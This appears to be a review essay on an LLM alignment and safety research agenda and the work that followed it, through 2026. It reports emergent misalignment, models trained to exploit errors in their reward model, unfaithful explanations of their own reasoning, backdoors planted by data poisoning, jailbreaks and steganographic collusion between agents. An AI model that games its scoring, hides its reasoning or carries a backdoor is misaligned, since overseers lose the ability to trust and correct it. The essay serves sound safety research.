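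In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that finetuning a model on one kind of bad behaviour can cause other kinds, an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up by other researchers, they finetuned aligned models on conversations in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model, showed the strongest effects.

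Two controls help to explain the result. Finetuning on secure code did not cause the change, and neither did finetuning on insecure code presented as educational, which gave the assistant an innocent reason for writing it. The models therefore seem to have generalised from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. A developer who checked only the code would have missed this difference in intent.

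Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended this work in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They produced the effect with other kinds of bad data, with reinforcement learning, and in models that had never had safety training. They also found that finetuning an affected model on a few hundred benign examples restored its good behaviour, so the damage looks easy to repair once noticed. It is harder to tell whether the repair removes the misalignment or adds another wrapper.

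### Evaluation

A developer then has to find out whether the training worked. Anwar and colleagues say LLM evaluation is in crisis. Some of the errors they list lead testers to overestimate a model's capabilities and others to underestimate them, so testers can't correct for them by adding a fixed margin.

Tests can underestimate a model's abilities because its performance depends on how it is prompted. GPT-4's accuracy on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 53.9% to 84.3% when researchers used special prompts and let the model run code.

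Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, can make the model seem more capable than it is. GPT-4 did better on popular programming problems than on obscure ones if they dated from before its training cutoff, but popularity made no difference for later problems. This suggests that the model had seen some of the earlier problems, or discussions of them. Excluding a test's original sources barely helps, because copies spread across the internet. For MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark, it reduced contamination by only 1.5%.

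Models can also use shortcuts to answer test questions. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the standard multiple-choice test of biological-threat knowledge, compared with 25% for random guessing. They had to discard every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone. Otherwise, they might have concluded that filtering had failed when the models were only good at guessing.

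Many tasks have no answer key, so developers ask people or other models to judge the answers. Model judges tend to give higher scores to longer answers, answers in a particular position, and their own output. Human judges are also biased, and crowd workers commonly use LLMs to do the judging. As models take on work that people can't easily check, developers will need other methods, such as having models debate each other or splitting a task into parts small enough to check. Anwar and colleagues doubt that most real tasks can be split cleanly.

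Safety training concentrates on well-known failures in simple settings, so a good score on a familiar safety test may reflect that training more than how the model will behave in use. ChatGPT, for example, seemed free of stereotypes in simple tests but showed them strongly when researchers asked it to play a character.

### An outside review of one company's evidence

Anthropic's risk reports are a practical test of how much assurance these methods can give. The company published its second in August 2026. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that models scored too well for the tests to distinguish between them.

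Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the misalignment rating with several claims. Its models are unlikely to be concealing strong capabilities. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about should do little harm, and the models are very unlikely to have undetected severe misalignment of a kind that would show up across all contexts. Safeguards would probably catch much of what remained. The company acknowledges that each claim could be wrong. For example, models might conceal stronger capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes.

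METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

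The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Even so, their reasoning is a problem for assurance because it relies on models having limited capabilities. That argument weakens as models become more capable, and it depends on the evaluations whose faults Anwar and colleagues catalogued.

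METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how quickly such an argument can come into doubt. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated R&D was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

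Reviewers had much better access by then, but in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The public therefore has to trust METR on much of the case.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk about auditing. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report.

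### Interpretability

If behavioural tests are inconclusive, the natural alternative is to look inside the model. Anwar and colleagues had three main doubts about the tools available for this in 2024.

Researchers must make assumptions about how a network organises its computation, and some of these have turned out to be wrong. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, though early work assumed that each neuron stood for only one. Two popular methods for showing which parts of an input mattered can provably fail to beat random guessing when used to infer a model's behaviour.

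Models may also use concepts that people don't have. Researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a game-playing system, and taught them to expert players. The experts could understand the concepts but struggled to learn those that conflicted with their own ideas of good play.

The third doubt concerns validation. Interpretability methods have repeatedly become popular because of persuasive examples and then failed basic tests. One team had GPT-4 write explanations of individual neurons, and others found high error rates in those explanations. A model's written reasoning can also be misleading. If a user hints at a wrong answer, the model may adopt it and give a plausible justification that never mentions the hint. Anwar and colleagues wanted faithful explanations that cover at least 95% of the variation in a model's behaviour, but researchers had achieved this only for toy problems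 such as modular arithmetic.

Results since then have been better than that history suggests. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with the hidden goal of exploiting known errors in the system that scored its answers. They then asked four teams that did not know the goal to investigate, and three found it. Their techniques included sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that separate a model's internal activity into features that people can more easily interpret. The team that failed could only query the model and had no access to its internals or training data.

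Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to study emergent misalignment. Comparing models before and after finetuning, they found that a feature associated with toxic characters largely controlled the effect and could predict which models would show it. Rathi and Radford used sparse autoencoders to label medical tokens for their filter, which worked better than methods that learn from labelled examples. This use avoids the problem of validation, because testing the finished model on medicine shows whether the labels were good enough.

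In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced individual answers. When the model named the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first represented Texas internally. Replacing that representation with California's changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the sum and separately worked out its last digit, but when asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one. The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

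That is far below the agenda's standard. These tools are still clearly useful for finding problems, but they are much less useful for showing that there are none. An auditor can confirm a hidden goal once a tool has helped find it, even if the tool usually fails, but interpreting a search that finds nothing requires knowing how often the tool misses problems. The auditing experiment can't establish that rate because it used one model with one planted goal and gave the successful teams access to the training data.

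### Attacks on models

Jailbreaks and prompt injection can defeat a model's restrictions once it is in use. Anwar and colleagues think these attacks may be particularly hard to eliminate because models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from other text.

In data poisoning, an attacker places corrupted text where a developer will collect it for training, and the trained model then misbehaves when its input contains a particular trigger. This hidden flaw is called a backdoor. When the agenda appeared, researchers had shown that $60 was enough to poison the data for large image models, but nobody had done the same for LLM pretraining. One reason was the cost of training, which Anwar and colleagues estimated at about $300,000 for even the smallest model in Meta's LLaMA-2 family.

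"Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models" also asked whether larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning, because the evidence from finetuning conflicted. In one study, larger models were easier to poison on a specific task but harder to give a backdoor that worked everywhere. Another study found no substantial difference between models of 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

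Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested data poisoning during pretraining in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that about 250 poisoned documents compromised all of them to a similar degree. Rando was also a major contributor to the agenda.

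The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, poisoning the largest models would have taken more than 5,000 documents. Because the number needed is nearly constant, diluting the poisoned documents in a larger training set does not protect the model, and a larger set gives an attacker more places to insert them. In that sense larger models are more exposed, even though each document has about the same effect.

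The backdoor in the main experiments only made models produce gibberish, and commercial models are much larger than 13 billion parameters. The study therefore does not show whether so few documents could plant a more harmful backdoor, or whether a backdoor would survive the rest of a commercial developer's training. An earlier 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, which Anwar and colleagues cite, found that standard safety finetuning usually did little to remove a backdoor, and that backdoors were harder to remove from larger models.

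## Social and governance challenges, and how the agenda was received

A developer could solve every technical problem described so far and still release a model that imposes the wrong values, helps criminals or puts many people out of work. Anwar and colleagues therefore devote the third category of their agenda to five sociotechnical challenges: whose values a model should follow, malicious use, trustworthiness, economic disruption and governance. Solving these problems mainly requires expertise from outside AI, such as law or economics, and attention to the people and institutions around a model.

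Anwar and colleagues call the other 13 challenges "fully technical in nature" and admit that a separate social section oversimplifies how technical and social challenges are connected. They also say that they favoured social problems that research might help to solve, and that their discussion of governance leans towards the United States, Europe and China.

### Whose values a model should follow

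The agenda defines alignment only in terms of the developer's intentions. Its discussion of social and governance challenges drops that simplification and addresses the question of whose values a model should follow.

Developers commonly say that a model should be helpful, harmless and honest. Few people would object, because the three words are general enough for people to interpret them differently. A doctor and a worried parent might both want a "harmless" answer to a teenager's question about contraception but disagree about what it should contain.

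Developers, a fairly narrow and privileged group, often settle such details implicitly. Anwar and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which LLMs' answers to psychological tasks most resembled those of people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. In another study, GPT-3's answers on issues such as gun control were closer to dominant American values than to those of other nations. Both studies tested old models, so they are better evidence that developers can impose values by accident than of the values current models express.

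How developers learn what people value also matters. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. People's choices can differ from what they say they want, or from what they would want if better informed. Someone who asks for frank criticism of an essay may pick the flattering reply. Anwar and colleagues suspect that developers rely on such choices largely because the method is convenient and has worked well.

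They extend this suspicion to what they call "lotteries". In 2021 Sara Hooker had described a hardware lottery, in which a research idea wins because it suits the available computers, whatever its merits. Convenience may similarly determine which values a model learns. Honesty is harder to measure than helpfulness, because a judge has to find out what is true, so developers who endorse honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness have generally concentrated on the last two. Convenience can also determine which methods win, since it is easier to ask people which of two answers they prefer than to have experts write good ones.

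Commercial pressure may add two more lotteries. Profits from a method pay for the staff and computing power that help it spread, and a method that makes a model a better base for other products spreads along with those products. In their forum post, Krueger and Anwar say that safety researchers don't appreciate these effects enough. The agenda offers little evidence of how strong the effects are and mostly calls for others to measure them. Honesty is the most convincing example. Bengio's Scientist AI would put honesty first, which requires a different way of training models.

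Even a developer that consulted everyone would have to combine conflicting answers. Anwar and colleagues point to social choice theory, the study of how to aggregate individual preferences, which has long known that majority voting can fail at this. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three values:

- Group 1 puts honesty first, then kindness, then caution.
- Group 2 puts kindness first, then caution, then honesty.
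- Group 3 puts caution first, then honesty, then kindness.

If two groups out of three prefer honesty to kindness, two prefer kindness to caution, and two prefer caution to honesty, the majority has no consistent ranking, so whoever designs the procedure partly decides the result. Anwar and colleagues also warn of "participation washing", where a company appears to consult the public without being committed to using what it hears.

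"Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models" questions whether "value alignment" is the right way to frame the problem. The phrase may suggest that a technical fix exists, and it directs attention to the model alone, although people may use the model to exercise power over others. An LLM also may not have stable values to align, since it can adopt many personas that behave quite differently.

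### Malicious use

In the 2024 agenda, Anwar and colleagues expected LLMs to help criminals write personalised phishing messages, find software flaws and produce malware, but described the evidence as mixed. Models could help create new attacks, though usually only when the user already had some expertise. The researchers thought it plausible that better coding abilities would remove that requirement, and suggested monitoring the risk by testing how well models code autonomously.

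In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on a much harder test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models compromised the institute's most difficult simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded, and no model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

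The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The test is therefore evidence of what the models can do, but not of what an ordinary customer could get them to do against an alert security team. It still answers much of the agenda's question about expertise, because the models needed no expert under these conditions.

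Anwar and colleagues also asked whether LLMs would help attackers more than defenders. Testing attackers alone can't show this, because defenders can use the same abilities to find and fix flaws first.

The evidence on biological weapons was thinner in 2024. Some researchers had found that people with little background could use LLMs to make progress towards producing a dangerous pathogen, but later studies found the models no more helpful than an internet search. All the studies were small and inconclusive. Krueger and Anwar warned in their post that policymakers' focus on terrorists with weapons of mass destruction rested on so little evidence that it threatened the credibility of people who worry about existential risk.

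Governments can misuse models too. Much automated censorship in 2024 relied on matching keywords, which people could evade with careful phrasing. An LLM can follow the meaning of a text and, with speech recognition, of a phone call. The agenda suggests steganography as one defence, but elsewhere treats it as a danger because agents could use it to collude. A method that hides dissidents' messages from a monitor would also hide those of misbehaving agents, and the agenda does not resolve this conflict.

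To deter misuse, investigators need to know which model and which user produced a text. Developers can place a watermark, a detectable statistical pattern, in a model's output, but anyone who downloads an open model may be able to remove the watermark.

### Accidental harm and economic disruption

A model can also harm the person using it without anyone intending harm. Anwar and colleagues call a system trustworthy if its users can be sure it won't harm them in this way. Their best-known example is an American lawyer who filed a brief citing a case that ChatGPT had invented. Developers often respond with disclaimers, which users learn to ignore. Privacy is harder to define once a model deals with several people, because sharing a fact with one of them may be harmless while sharing it with another breaches a confidence. Models in 2024 often revealed such information when a person would not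 have, and neither better prompts nor output filters made them behave as people would.

The economic challenge is mainly about who gains from LLMs. New technology has displaced workers since the Industrial Revolution, and growing demand has usually created other jobs for them. "Foundational Challenges" gives three reasons why LLMs might break this pattern: jobs may change faster than people can retrain, a smaller share of income may go to labour, and eventually machines might do nearly all work, which would push wages down to the cost of running the machines. The high cost of training also favours a market with very few suppliers. Access also varies by language, since ChatGPT could cost up to 15 times as much to use in some languages as in others.

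One of the agenda's less familiar safety concerns is that automation could take away employees' leverage over their companies. Companies need skilled staff, who can refuse to do work they think is wrong, as Google employees did when they protested against Project Maven, a military AI contract. In 2026, employees of AI companies still had enough leverage to join the debate over whether governments should slow AI down.

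### Whether governments should slow AI down

The agenda gives several reasons why governing LLMs is difficult. The scientific understanding that regulators need doesn't exist yet, and governments move more slowly than developers. Most AI practitioners might prefer a cautious approach, but competition can push each company to take more risk than it would like. Companies with large lobbying budgets may shape the rules in their own favour. It is also unclear who should be liable when an agent causes harm.

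Anwar and colleagues ask whether governments should moderate the pace of AI progress, and leave the question open. They describe the 2023 proposal for a temporary pause to give researchers time to develop safety protocols. They also report the objections that safety research might become too closely fitted to the models that existed when the pause began, and that governments might be unable to enforce the pause.

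"Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models" describes computing power as one of the more promising means of controlling AI. Frontier models need a great deal of it, and the cloud companies that supply it could help check whether developers are complying. Developers might evade such controls by disguising their computations or spreading training over ordinary consumer hardware. The controls could also threaten privacy and concentrate power.

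By 2026 a slowdown had support inside the industry. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, called for a slowdown in September. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* in December that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed him.

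In November, Amodei proposed legislation for frontier laboratories in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

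One of the two older objections is weaker against this plan. Safety research is less likely to become outdated during the wait, because researchers would be studying the newest model. The other objection, enforcement, remains a problem, especially across borders. The wait is also short for the science it is meant to allow, because the agenda's authors thought a typical question on their list would take a dissertation. Evaluators would have time to test a model, but probably not to work out why it behaves as it does.

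David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The agenda treats regulatory capture as a serious danger and reports the same criticism of earlier proposals to license developers. The November plan's rules would apply first to the companies whose leaders asked for a slowdown, which weakens the charge somewhat. But those companies could more easily afford to comply than a newcomer approaching the frontier.

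### How other researchers received the agenda

Soon after the agenda appeared, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reviewed it in the widely read newsletter *Import AI* (issue 370, 2024). He counted 213 questions (the journal version has 214) and wrote that the paper made no new contributions but was a "handy one-stop shop" for the technical problems. That is a little harsh, since the three proposed definitions of a capability and the extension of Hooker's lottery to values are modest contributions. But it is a fair description of the paper as a whole and close to what the authors intended, because they had promised newcomers an educational resource.

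The long list made Clark think about how few people were available to work on it. Clark guessed there were single-digit thousands, with perhaps a few hundred doing work that made a real difference. Societies had taken decades to absorb electricity and steam power, with far more people and institutions managing the change.

Krueger was more concerned with how those few people divided the work. In the post of 6 June 2024, Krueger and Anwar complained that safety researchers, particularly junior ones, were clustering around a few topics such as interpretability, supervising models on tasks that people can't easily check, and jailbreaks. They thought the field should spread its efforts because nobody knows which line of research will succeed. The neglected topics they named were data poisoning, removing undiscovered harmful capabilities, and methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training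 data.

They also criticised safety researchers who dismissed social questions as irrelevant. They argued that a researcher could reasonably leave those questions out of a narrow technical problem, but not out of the larger project of preventing an existential catastrophe. The only substantive reply to the post on the forum was the objection to the term "safety-performance trade-offs". Neither that commenter nor Clark disputed the choice of problems.

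Anwar also presented the list to other audiences, including the 38 people who attended an online BuzzRobot talk, *What makes LLM alignment and safety challenging?* Some of the neglected topics have since attracted strong work, including the 2025 study of poisoning during pretraining. One of the agenda's major contributors co-wrote that study, so the agenda may have reflected existing research interests more than it created new ones.

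### A survey built on the agenda

Joe O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), researchers connected with the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, made more substantial use of the agenda in *Expert Survey*. They wanted to know which technical problems funders should support first, and the agenda doesn't rank its challenges. They took their first list of topics largely from the agenda and revised it with about 15 experts, ending with 105 research areas in 20 categories. The survey also cites the agenda in passing as one of several overviews of the field, which is much weaker evidence of influence than a questionnaire built on the agenda's categories.

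The researchers invited 515 people, mainly people whose papers they had chosen as examples of each area, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents rated only areas they knew, scoring their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress.

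Joe O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied the two averages to get what they called a promise score, with a maximum of 25. The study of how abilities emerge as models grow came first:

5.00 (importance) × 4.25 (tractability) = 21.25.

The table shows eight of the 15 areas that they listed as most promising, with the number of ratings behind each average in brackets.

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
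|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergence and scaling patterns | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests of whether a model deceives, schemes, persuades or understands its own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Tools for tracking what LLM-agents do | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests of cyber capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
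| 6 | Detecting hidden or unmeasured capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 10 | Managing conflicts between values | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) | 18.00 |
| 12 | Mechanisms and limits of LLM reasoning | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) | 17.50 |

The exact order means little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and if one of them had given it 4 instead of 5, its average would have fallen to 4.67 and its score to 19.83, putting it third. The survey gathered 546 assessments, about five for each of the 105 areas, and the researchers excluded 29 areas with too few ratings. They describe the results as directional.

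The survey's broader patterns are more believable. Six of the top ten areas involve better tests for dangerous capabilities. Every area in the multi-agent interactions category ranked in the top 30, while traditional machine-learning theory ranked low. Monitoring agents and detecting hidden capabilities both ranked high, based on 9 and 16 ratings respectively, which is a lot for this survey.

The scoring method gives lower scores to problems that are important but slow or expensive to solve. Access control and interface hardening, which concern who can reach a model and how, averaged 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, giving a score of about 13. Several other security problems, including protecting a model's parameters from theft, also rated high on importance and low on tractability. None of the agenda's 18 challenges is devoted to that kind of security, so the survey also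 suggests a gap in the list. Respondents proposed 16 research directions that were not in the questionnaire.

Of the 53 respondents, 52 gave at least one area an average of 4 or more on both questions. Joe O'Brien and colleagues present this as a strong signal for funders, but they had recruited people for their work in these areas and asked them to rate what they knew best. Most researchers would probably think their own subject worth $10 million. The survey is also not fully independent of the agenda, because O'Brien and colleagues thank Anwar, Krueger and Peter Hase, another major contributor to the agenda, for their help.

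The researchers limited the survey to technical remedies and left out governance and other sociotechnical work, so it can't test Krueger's claim that the field neglects those subjects. The questionnaire did keep some topics on ethics and values. Managing conflicts between values ranked tenth, ahead of every area of interpretability, although only four people rated it.
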